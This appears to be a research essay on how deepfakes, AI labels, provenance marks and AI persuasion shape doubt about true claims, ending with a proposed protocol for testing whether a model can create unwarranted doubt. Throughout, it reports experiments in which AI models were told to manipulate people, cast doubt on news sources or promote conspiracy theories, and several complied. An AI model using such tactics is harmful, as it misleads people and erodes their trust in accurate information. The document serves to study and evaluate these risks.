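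In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a 2025 experiment with British adults, an AI label on an article lowered its perceived accuracy but had little wider effect. The researchers strengthened the study by drawing their sample at random from the population instead of relying on volunteers.

### How labels affect unlabelled items

Warning labels on some items can change how much people trust the rest. People may assume that anything without a label has passed a check, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. Or they may take the labels as a sign that fakes are common, and trust unlabelled items less.

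Either response can be reasonable. Suppose a platform labels some of the fakes and never labels an authentic item by mistake. The chance that an unlabelled item is authentic is then:

share authentic ÷ (share authentic + share fake × share of fakes without a label)

If 20 percent of items are fake and the platform labels half of them, this is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.89. Without labels it would be 0.80, so people should trust unlabelled items a little more than before. But their trust will depend on what they assume:

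| Viewer's assumption | Confidence in an unlabelled item |
| --- | --- |
| 20% of items are fake and the platform labels half of them (correct) | 0.89 |
| 20% are fake and the platform labels 90% of them | 0.98 |
| 50% are fake and the platform labels half of them | 0.67 |

The second viewer trusts unlabelled items too much and the third trusts them too little. If a study included equal numbers of both, their average confidence would be about 0.82, close to the 0.80 they would have had without labels if they had known the true share of fakes. Finding no average effect on unlabelled items is therefore weak evidence that labels do not change viewers' trust in them.

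Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI images were labelled, people were more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images, as the implied truth effect predicts. They note, however, that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. Among Höltervennhoff's participants who saw only correct labels, 67 percent said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49 percent thought that some human-made images had one, though there were no such errors. The questions were somewhat leading, so these figures probably overstate how many people had suspected errors on their own.

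### Marks that show where a recording came from

A *provenance mark* records a file's origin and edits. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, and software can later check whether anyone has tampered with that record. In principle, this could reduce doubt about authentic recordings as well as expose fakes.

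Many authentic recordings lack a mark by the time people see them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the mark. Suppose again that 20 percent of recordings are fake, that no fake has a camera's mark, and that 10 percent of authentic recordings still have one. A viewer who sees no mark should lower her confidence that a recording is authentic only from 0.80 to 0.78. If 90 percent of authentic recordings kept their marks, she should lower it to 0.29. People who think marks are much more common than they are will therefore doubt many authentic recordings without good reason.

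People can also trust a mark too much. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that C2PA's system was not designed to determine authenticity, and that promotional material has sometimes overstated what it can do. The specifications don't guarantee that two approved checking programs will agree about the same file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines "authentic media" by its origin in a capture device, such as a camera. By that definition, a real photograph of one war is authentic even if its caption says it shows another. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) treats marks as evidence about how someone produced a file, and recommends checking the event and the caption separately.

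These are technical and policy analyses, not experiments on viewers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which people confused the credibility of media with that of its provenance mark. An experiment on doubt would need authentic recordings with and without marks, because the people most likely to be harmed are those whose real footage has lost its mark.

### A briefing that did not increase doubt about true claims

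Teaching people about misinformation doesn't always make them doubt true claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy. In July 2026 they tested a briefing on these strategies with 749 American adults. The full version included practice with feedback and a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Other groups got the reminder alone, a prompt to consider accuracy, the strategies without the reminder, or nothing.

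Each participant rated their belief in 7 true claims and 13 AI-generated false ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Belief in the false claims averaged 3.03 without a briefing and 2.80 with the full one. The gap between belief in true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.58, so average discernment did not improve significantly. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap was 0.42 points wider, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80.

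The similar averages for true claims don't by themselves show that the briefing caused little or no cynicism, because a small study could find similar averages by chance. With 20 people per group instead of about 150, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 0.6, so the briefing could have lowered belief by half a point without anyone detecting it.

An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is small. Researchers first choose a bound, ideally the smallest change that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out a fall as large as the bound, and whether they rule out a rise that large. Guo and colleagues used a bound of 0.3 standard deviations, which was about 0.29 points. The difference between the full briefing and no briefing was 0.003 points, and the reported figures imply a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that difference)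 of about 0.112. The two tests are:

against a fall: (0.29 + 0.003) ÷ 0.112 = 2.6

against a rise: (0.29 − 0.003) ÷ 0.112 = 2.6

Both results exceed the usual threshold of 1.65, so the two groups count as equivalent. All the other briefings passed this test too. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the bounds gives the same answer.

Guo and colleagues' finding of equivalence depends on how wide their bound is. In the American experiment by Hoes and colleagues, belief in true statements fell by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. A loss of that size would fall within Guo and colleagues' bound, so it could count as "equivalent". Their data set a tighter limit than the bound, ruling out falls of more than about 0.19 standard deviations for the full briefing, but a fall of 0.15 remains possible.

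A stricter bound requires a much larger study. For an 80 percent chance of passing when there is truly no difference, researchers need roughly:

people per group = 17 ÷ bound²

That is about 190 people per group for a bound of 0.3 standard deviations, and 1,700 for a bound of 0.1.

The result has other limits. Equivalence held for true claims overall, but the estimate for unfamiliar ones was too imprecise to establish it. The improvement on unfamiliar claims also depends on familiarity ratings that participants gave after the briefing. About 15 percent of people in the groups that learned the strategies dropped out, compared with 8 percent in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. Participants judged written claims after learning about persuasion, so the experiment can't show that a warning about deepfakes would leave trust in recordings intact.

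Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to AI models that rated claims while playing the part of American adults. The strategies alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and left its average rating of false claims at 4.38. Adding the reminder raised its average rating of true claims to 5.40 and lowered that of false claims to 3.44. In people, the strategies caused no detectable loss of belief in true claims even without the reminder, so the experiment doesn't show that people need the reminder.

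### Deepfakes that still persuade after a warning

Doubt can also be too weak. Someone who knows that a confession video is fake should give it no weight as evidence, but many people still do. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 Americans read a warning that the video was a deepfake and then watched the fake confession to bribery. Another 100 watched the real footage with noise covering the incriminating words. The average guilt rating, again from −3 to +3, was 0.87 in the first group and −0.40 in the second.

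Some people ignored the warning, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Of the 75, 52 said the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. Of those 52, 28 (54 percent) thought the official was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. In the two later experiments, the equivalent shares were 45 and 50 percent.

Because the official was fictional, participants may have treated the fake confession as part of a story and answered according to what the story seemed to imply. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

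Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger British experiments, with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Even those warned that the video was probably fake rated the politician as more likely to be guilty than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The video still had half as much effect on participants who got the warning and the unflattering introduction as on those who got the flattering introduction and no warning.

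Some of the remaining influence may have been reasonable, because the warning left open the possibility that the video was real. Suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the politician did it. If she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the video is real, and would be 0.9 sure of his guilt if it were, her estimate should rise to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.22. To measure how much of the influence is unwarranted, researchers would have to ask viewers how likely they think the video is to be real.

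People who were warned still believed the fake too much, and the warning also made them trust the narrator's introduction less. Spearing and colleagues showed each person only one video, so they couldn't test whether this distrust would spread to a second.

Labels may not make a message less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Telling them that an AI model had written it did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. The deepfake results are more worrying, because a fake confession is no evidence of a crime, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

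Because people's beliefs about a recording and about the event it shows can change separately, evaluators need to ask about both.

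## What current tests of AI persuasion and manipulation score

Most of the experiments described so far tested how people react to a fake, a warning or a politician's denial. Capability evaluations of persuasion instead test how far an AI model can change people's minds. Suppose a resident puts the chance that the mayor's recording is authentic at 90 percent, then lowers it to 55 percent after talking to a model. Her entropy has risen from 0.47 to 0.99 bits and, because the recording is authentic, her Brier score has worsened from 0.01 to 0.20. She has not come to believe anything false, so whether an evaluation would detect the change depends on how the researchers score her two answers.

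### Flips and strengthened beliefs

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its model Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read a set of cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they marked their position again and had a chance to act on it.

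The model's hidden goal was to move the participant towards one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues scored people differently depending on where they started. If the model argued for the side a person already favoured, or if she started at exactly 50, she could count only as having a *strengthened* belief. If it argued against her side, she could count only as having *flipped*. The paper's definitions for the policy studies give these results:

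| Model's position | Before | After | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against her side | 90 | 55 | Nothing |
| Against her side | 51 | 49 | Flip |
| For her side | 90 | 95 | Strengthened |
| For her side | 60 | 79 | Nothing |

A flip means crossing 50, and strengthening means moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The resident who fell from 90 to 55 would therefore count as unmoved, while changes of two and five points in other people would count as successes for the model. People who end at exactly 50 count as flipped in the health studies but not in the policy studies.

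These are the shares of people who flipped, among those who started on the other side:

| | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The paper reports these results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the investing studies, 327 people flipped and 175 didn't after talking to the model that was told to manipulate, compared with 153 and 282 after reading the cards:

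odds ratio = (327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 3.4

An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so the model could still have had an effect. If both had left people equally unsure, the comparison would not have shown that doubt, even with a better measure of it.

The figures also don't show how far the people who didn't flip moved. In the policy studies, the model given only a goal argued against 508 people, and 276 of them stayed on their own side or stopped at 50. Some may not have moved at all, while others may have fallen from 90 to 55. The published scores don't distinguish these cases, although the researchers collected the ratings needed to do so.

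The measures of behaviour have a similar gap. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. About 40 percent of people signed a petition that matched the goal of the model told to manipulate, compared with 34 percent for the cards. But the researchers always offered a petition that matched the person's final position. Someone who had fallen from 90 to 55 would see a petition for her original side, and signing it or not would not affect the model's score. The score would therefore miss the harm in the example of the mayor, which came from 30 residents who no longer signed.

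Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check Gemini's messages for eight manipulative tactics, including raising doubts about information from other people or from institutions such as the news media. At least one of the eight tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of messages when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a goal. People whose conversations included doubt about outside sources were more likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction, but this is only a correlation. The tactic counts describe what the model wrote and don't show whether readers came to doubt those sources.

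The questions participants answered afterwards don't show which. They rated how knowledgeable and balanced the chatbot was, and said whether they agreed with statements such as "I believe that AI will improve my life". None of the listed questions were about trust in news, recordings or public institutions.

The topics also limit what the test can show. Participants judged policies such as a national minimum wage, chose between two invented funds and compared invented supplements. Moving towards the middle on a minimum wage may be a sensible response to a good argument. Because the test had no claims known to be true or false, even a complete record of everyone's ratings couldn't show whether their beliefs had become less accurate.

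### Average changes in political opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a score that registers smaller changes. The study's lead researchers include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with statements of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

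The average effect was 9.4 points. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, it was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. For one model, GPT-4o, about 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

A person whose rating fell from 90 to 55 would add 35 points to her group's total change. But an average can't show whether many people became unsure or a smaller number switched sides. The scale also measures agreement with an opinion, so a rating of 55 on whether the government should raise a tax means weak support, not uncertainty about whether an event happened.

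Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the models' messages, not of people's beliefs. They used AI to extract 466,769 claims and rate each for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

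More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conversations, it made 5.6 claims on average and 16.0 percent were inaccurate, or about 0.9 per conversation. The inaccuracy may be a by-product, because telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

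These figures measure how much false material people read, but not how much of it they believed or whether anyone came to doubt something true. A model could cause such doubt with accurate claims alone, for instance by listing real cases of forged recordings to someone considering an authentic one.

Later studies have added stronger human competitors and measured behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, at changing attitudes on social and political issues. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures donations and a clicking task that raises money, as well as support for petitions and organisations. Actions matter to anyone studying doubt because unsure people often do nothing, and a campaign of doubt succeeds when people don't act. These experiments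 instead measure whether AI can get people to act.

### When lower confidence is the goal

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). Researchers who study conspiracy theories usually consider a fall from 90 to 55 a good result, although 55 is close to "uncertain". In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed something else, and it had not detectably recovered two months later.

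The paper also reports that 27.4 percent of people who discussed their theory with the AI "became uncertain", but this is the share who ended below 50, the point labelled "uncertain". It therefore excludes someone who fell from 90 to 55, which is close to that point, and includes someone who fell to 5 and is now almost sure that the theory is false.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, describe the same kind of change more accurately, as moving from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side. In their second experiment, talking to GPT-5.2 lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9. Of the people who started above 50, 23.1 percent ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. More than three quarters of the GPT-5.2 group who started above 50 did not end below it, so much of the average fall may come from people becoming less sure.

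In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI used facts and arguments, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told it to persuade without them. General suspicion wouldn't explain that difference, so there is some evidence that this doubt was a response to good reasons.

It is harder to tell whether any general suspicion spread. In the 2024 study, people who had argued with the AI about one conspiracy theory also believed 15 other widespread ones less, by about 3 points. They may have become better at judging such theories, or readier to doubt claims of any kind. The list included no ordinary true claims, so the results can't be used to separate discernment from response bias.

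Some conspiracies are real. If someone names a real one and the AI talks her out of it, her score improves by the researchers' definition, but her belief becomes less accurate. This risk may be greater soon after an event, when less evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studies theories at that stage.

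Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then had a model argue for or against it. An AI fact-checker rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it.

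This design comes close to measuring doubt about the truth. If a person's belief that the government controls people with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rises from 10 to 45, her belief in the true claim that it doesn't falls from 90 to 55. The experiment would record this as a 35-point rise in belief in the conspiracy theory. But because the researchers recruited only people who were already uncertain, the experiment can't show how easily AI makes confident people unsure.

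Trust in AI also rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against one. A test that measured only trust would have rated the misleading chatbot slightly higher. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. People may have learned something, or discovering that an AI had misled them may have made them warier.

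The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted the theories about as effectively. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the increase to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, so a low persuasion score can mean that a model refused to persuade people rather than that it was unable to.

### A score for weakened belief

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that would describe the resident's change properly. A *belief switch* occurs when someone crosses the midpoint, and a *belief shift* is how far they move towards or away from the AI's position. The paper also sorts changes into five categories, including *weakening*, in which a person becomes less certain after the AI disagrees with them. If the AI had disputed the mayor's recording, the resident's move from 90 to 55 would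 be a shift of 35 points with no switch, and would count as weakening.

In one experiment, 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Which responses had the most influence depended on how influence was measured. Very confident responses tended to shift people's beliefs but were less effective at making them switch sides, so counting only switches would underestimate the influence of an overconfident chatbot.

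The measures still have limits as a test of doubt. Participants couldn't leave the slider at 50, because the researchers wanted them to take a side. A person with no idea had to choose 49 or 51, and a later move of two points could count as a switch. Weakening also depends on what the AI argued, whether or not it was true. If the AI correctly disputes a false claim, weakening is an improvement, so an evaluator would have to report it separately for true and false claims.

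It is harder to score a model that doesn't take a side. If a chatbot tells the resident that nobody can be sure about recordings any more, without claiming that this one is fake, it gives her no position to shift towards, but she may still end at 55. Google DeepMind's test, the British study and the conspiracy experiments all gave the model a side to argue for. None gave it the task that Fred Panzer described for the tobacco industry, which was to create doubt about a charge without denying it.

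### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked four categories of risk and graded each from "low" to "critical". Persuasion was one of the four, which also included cyberattacks and weapons. The *Preparedness Framework* that replaced it in April 2025 tracks three areas of capability and does not include persuasion.

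OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion in other ways. These include rules for how its models should behave (the Model Spec), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Limits and investigations may stop a harmful campaign, but they don't measure how many readers it left unsure.

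Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it checks new models for dangerous capabilities. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company's model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro include results from the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe. The choice to count flips and strengthened beliefs therefore affects how the company judges a model it releases.

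Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The code, published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that companies with the most capable models agree to assess.

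Induced uncertainty could be such an outcome, but it would be easy to overlook. A resident who becomes less sure about one recording has hardly suffered significant harm, but if 30 residents do, the town can lose its petition. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about manipulation in general as a reason to measure small effects on individuals. The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later policy whose definition of systemic risk refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". A company applying that standard would need to estimate how many people a model might leave in doubt and what they would then fail to do.

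### Images and video

All the tests above use text. Akbulut and colleagues leave audio and video to future research. They also didn't assess what happens when someone uses a model to make deceptive material for a wider campaign, which is how deepfakes usually reach their audience.

Researchers have compared image generators by their effect on viewers, but mainly to test whether people can spot the fakes. Tan and colleagues' experiment with six generators is unusually informative because it also recorded how often people rejected authentic photographs. But every participant saw both authentic and generated pictures, so the experiment couldn't show whether a better generator makes people doubt authentic pictures more. Testing that would require a comparison like Wolf and colleagues', in which only one group watched AI videos before judging real ones. However, they designed their experiment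 to study viewers, not to rate a generator before its release.

The table shows how each of the main text-based tests would treat a fall from 90 to 55 in someone's belief in a true claim:

| Test | Outcome recorded | True claims included? | Can the doubt show? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Flipped or strengthened belief, and actions that suit the model's goal | No: policies, funds and supplements | No |
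| Hackenburg and colleagues | Average agreement with a political opinion | No, though researchers checked the AI's own claims | Only as part of an average |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) and *Just the Facts* | Belief in a conspiracy theory the person already accepts | Only if the person names a real conspiracy | Yes, but as a success |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory the person is unsure about | About 2% of the theories | No, because people start out unsure |
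| Wu and colleagues | Switches, shifts and weakening | Factual claims in half of the trials | Yes, as weakening, if the AI disagrees |

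## Adding doubt to tests of what an AI model can do

A resident who becomes less sure of an authentic recording barely registers in current tests of AI persuasion. The argument for adding a test that looks for such doubt has four steps:

1. Doubt about true claims can cause harm.
2. AI models can produce it.
3. Scores that count only false beliefs miss it.
4. Capability evaluations should therefore score it.

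Each step faces a serious objection, and the replies affect how the test should work.

### Doubt that people ought to have

The mayor's town lost its petition even though the number of residents with a false belief never rose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that this kind of harm may matter more than deception. Earlier research found that fake news changed few minds and mostly reached people who already agreed with it. If deepfakes work the same way, their main effect may be to give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI manipulation could erode public trust in information.

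Some doubt is warranted, however, so a test that treated every loss of confidence as harm would favour models that make people credulous. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on risks that developers rarely measure, recommends "justified trust, not maximal trust" as the goal for AI systems.

An evaluator can separate warranted doubt from unwarranted doubt by giving some participants accurate information about the recording, including how common such forgeries are. Suppose belief in the recording averages 82 percent among people who hear nothing, 75 percent among those who get the accurate information and 64 percent among those who talk to a model that tries to create doubt. Of the 18 points lost with the model, seven are warranted and 11 are not. This split depends on what the accurate information includes. Where nobody knows how common forgeries are, the evaluator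 could test two versions, one with a low estimate and one with a high one.

### What a single model adds

There is already some evidence that AI can make people doubt the truth. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), participants rated news headlines with or without deceptive explanations written by AI. The explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones. Overall, ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate than those made without feedback.

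But the doubt that worries people may come from the whole media environment. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no single AI deployment fundamentally undermines shared knowledge, although many together can. If so, a test of one model might find little effect and wrongly reassure the model's developer.

Random assignment answers part of this objection. Participants in every group have lived through the same scandals and seen the same fakes, so a difference between groups shows what the model added. It can't show what happens when many such models operate at once. For that, researchers would need measures of communities, such as how long a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic and how much effort it takes to verify a claim, both proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026). These would complement a test of one model, but they come too late to inform a decision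 about releasing it.

Experiments have also often found no effect on general trust. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, false claims of fakery didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence. In Hoes and colleagues' experiments, most posts left trust in institutions unchanged, though several lowered belief in true statements. An evaluator should therefore treat belief in specific true claims as the main result and trust as a secondary one. Those experiments used a single denial or a couple of posts, which is weaker than a conversation with a model that answers every objection. If a large enough test of such conversations found no effect, that would be useful evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause doubt.

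### When "nobody can know" is a false belief

Assessments of disinformation often focus on the effects of believing it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) uses a model of harm that covers what would follow from a claim "if believed". A post that leaves readers unsure about a true claim, without persuading them of anything, doesn't fit that model easily.

One could argue that doubt doesn't need a new score. A person who concludes that nobody can ever tell whether a recording is real believes a false claim, because investigators often can tell. Evaluators could add that claim to the falsehoods they already test.

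Tests that count false beliefs should include the belief that nobody can tell whether any recording is real, but this would catch only some of the harm. Suppose that 30 of 100 people stop believing a real recording of a mayor after talking to a model, and that ten of them now agree that nobody can tell whether any recording is real. The other 20 still think that recordings can be checked, but are no longer sure about this one. Counting false beliefs would miss those 20, even though they, like the ten, would not sign a petition based on the recording.

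### Honest hedging and correct debunking

A score for doubt could make models worse if developers trained them to do well on it. For example, someone might show a chatbot an authentic clip that nobody has verified yet. The chatbot tells her that the clip is unverified, and her confidence that it is real falls from 90 to 70 percent. If the developer penalised that fall, training would favour a chatbot that vouches for clips it can't check. Penalising any loss of confidence would also discourage models from talking people out of conspiracy theories.

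Counting doubtful language in a model's messages has the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations in which one AI model played the participant and another simply helped it reach a decision. Their AI judge flagged manipulative tactics in only 1.9 percent of the helper's messages, but doubt about outside sources made up a larger share of what it flagged than when the model was trying to persuade. Some of that doubt may have been sensible caution. The judge classified clear examples with 95 percent accuracy, but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

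An evaluator can reduce the danger in three ways. She can score a model only when she has told it to create doubt, so that its ordinary hedging doesn't affect the score. She can subtract the doubt that accurate information would have caused. And she can report results for true and false claims separately, so that a fall in belief in a false claim counts as a benefit.

Testing a model with instructions to create doubt shows what it can do for a person who wants to mislead others. Measuring how often the model creates unwarranted doubt without such instructions would need a second test with ordinary questions.

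### One risk number or several results

Suppose one model gives 20 people in 100 a false belief and leaves 5 newly unsure, while another gives 5 a false belief and leaves 20 newly unsure. Adding the two results scores both models at 25. Counting false beliefs double gives the first model 45 and the second 30, and counting doubt double swaps those scores. Nobody has evidence for a general choice of weights, because the harm from each error depends on the claim and on what people would otherwise have done.

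A single number would also hide which response is needed. A fact-checker can rebut a specific falsehood, but people who have become unsure need evidence that a recording is authentic.

Existing persuasion scores are already hard to combine. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

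Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues score a model's refusal to manipulate someone as zero, so their score measures the model as people would encounter it. Leaving refusals out measures how well the model persuades when it complies. The two scores can differ widely. When Costello and colleagues told models to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to in 97 percent of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21 percent. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who talked to GPT-5.2 under those instructions, because it mostly argued against the theory. A developer should publish both versions of a doubt score, since a later user may find a way around the refusals.

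The strongest case is for reporting doubt as a separate result alongside false belief, and the case for combining the two into a single risk score is weak.

### The closest existing work

A search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no proposal or pilot that scores an AI model's ability to cause confusion or reduce trust in true claims. Akbulut and colleagues come close. They count two tactics for creating doubt, one about outside sources and the other about the user's own perception, but only in the model's messages.

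*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations for 15 manipulative strategies, including obfuscation. The study tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user, and rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. Emotional blackmail correlated strongly with lower ratings (−0.81), but obfuscation did not (−0.08, which could be chance). Obfuscation may be ineffective, or the rating may miss its effect, because someone can be confused without giving in.

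*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes ConvinceMe, a benchmark from researchers at Google that can measure partial changes in belief. One model argues for a true or false statement, and a jury of other models rates the statement before and after the argument. The score is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A fall in belief from 90 to 55 percent and a rise from 55 to 90 both score about 0.12 bits, so detecting doubt also requires recording the direction of the change. The benchmark measures the beliefs of AI models rather than those of people.

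Costello and colleagues come closest to proposing the missing experiment, because they name "sowing doubt in skeptics" as an important next step.

### A protocol with four groups

The target claim in this example is that a recording of a former mayor taking a bribe is authentic. Investigators have verified it, and the mayor no longer holds office. Participants first read a short account of the case and rate the claim. Only people who give it a probability of at least 70 percent continue, because others have little belief to lose. The researchers then assign them at random to one of four groups:

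- *No contact.* They answer all the questions but don't talk to a model.
- *Accurate information.* A model explains how investigators checked the recording and how common such forgeries are.
- *Falsehood.* A model argues that the recording is a deepfake.
- *Doubt.* A model tries to leave them unsure whether the recording is real, without claiming that it is fake.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows why the no-contact group matters. In the experiment, 274 Americans either played the part of an AI model in training or watched a video on the history of AI. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale in the first group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the second, with no detectable difference between the groups. Both activities may have lowered trust, or people may have answered differently simply because the researchers asked twice. A group that did neither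 activity would have shown which explanation was right.

Here the no-contact group also corrects for the way the researchers chose participants. Some people who first answered 85 percent were less sure than that and will give a lower figure next time, even if nothing happens in between.

Participants rate four kinds of claim:

| Claims | Example | What a fall in belief would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
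| Target claim | The recording of the bribe is authentic | The model created doubt about its subject |
| Related true claims | Other recordings from the same investigation are authentic | The doubt spread within the topic |
| Unrelated true claims | Footage of a flood abroad is authentic | The doubt became general |
| False claims | A fabricated video of an explosion is authentic | People judged better, or became suspicious of everything |

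For each claim, participants give a probability from 0 to 100 percent and then say whether the number is an estimate or means "I don't know". They do this before the conversation, right after it and four weeks later. After the second round, they rate their trust in the newspaper that published the recording. The researchers then offer everyone a link to the investigators' findings and record who opens it. The link has to come after these ratings because reading the findings could change them.

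A single recording could be unusually easy to doubt, so a real evaluation should use perhaps 20 target claims and assign each participant one at random. People should also read a sample of the conversations to check whether the model in the doubt group often says that the recording is fake. If it does, the last two groups are testing the same thing.

### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. For two groups of equal size:

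people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The effect is in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.15:

2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0225 = 697

So each group needs about 700 people, and the test needs 2,800. An effect of 0.15 is a sensible size to look for in unrelated true claims, because it is at the lower end of the drops in belief in true statements that Hoes and colleagues detected. The effect on the target claim should be much larger. Detecting half a standard deviation would take only 63 people per group, so a small study could show that a model creates doubt about the target claim but provide almost no evidence on whether the doubt spreads.

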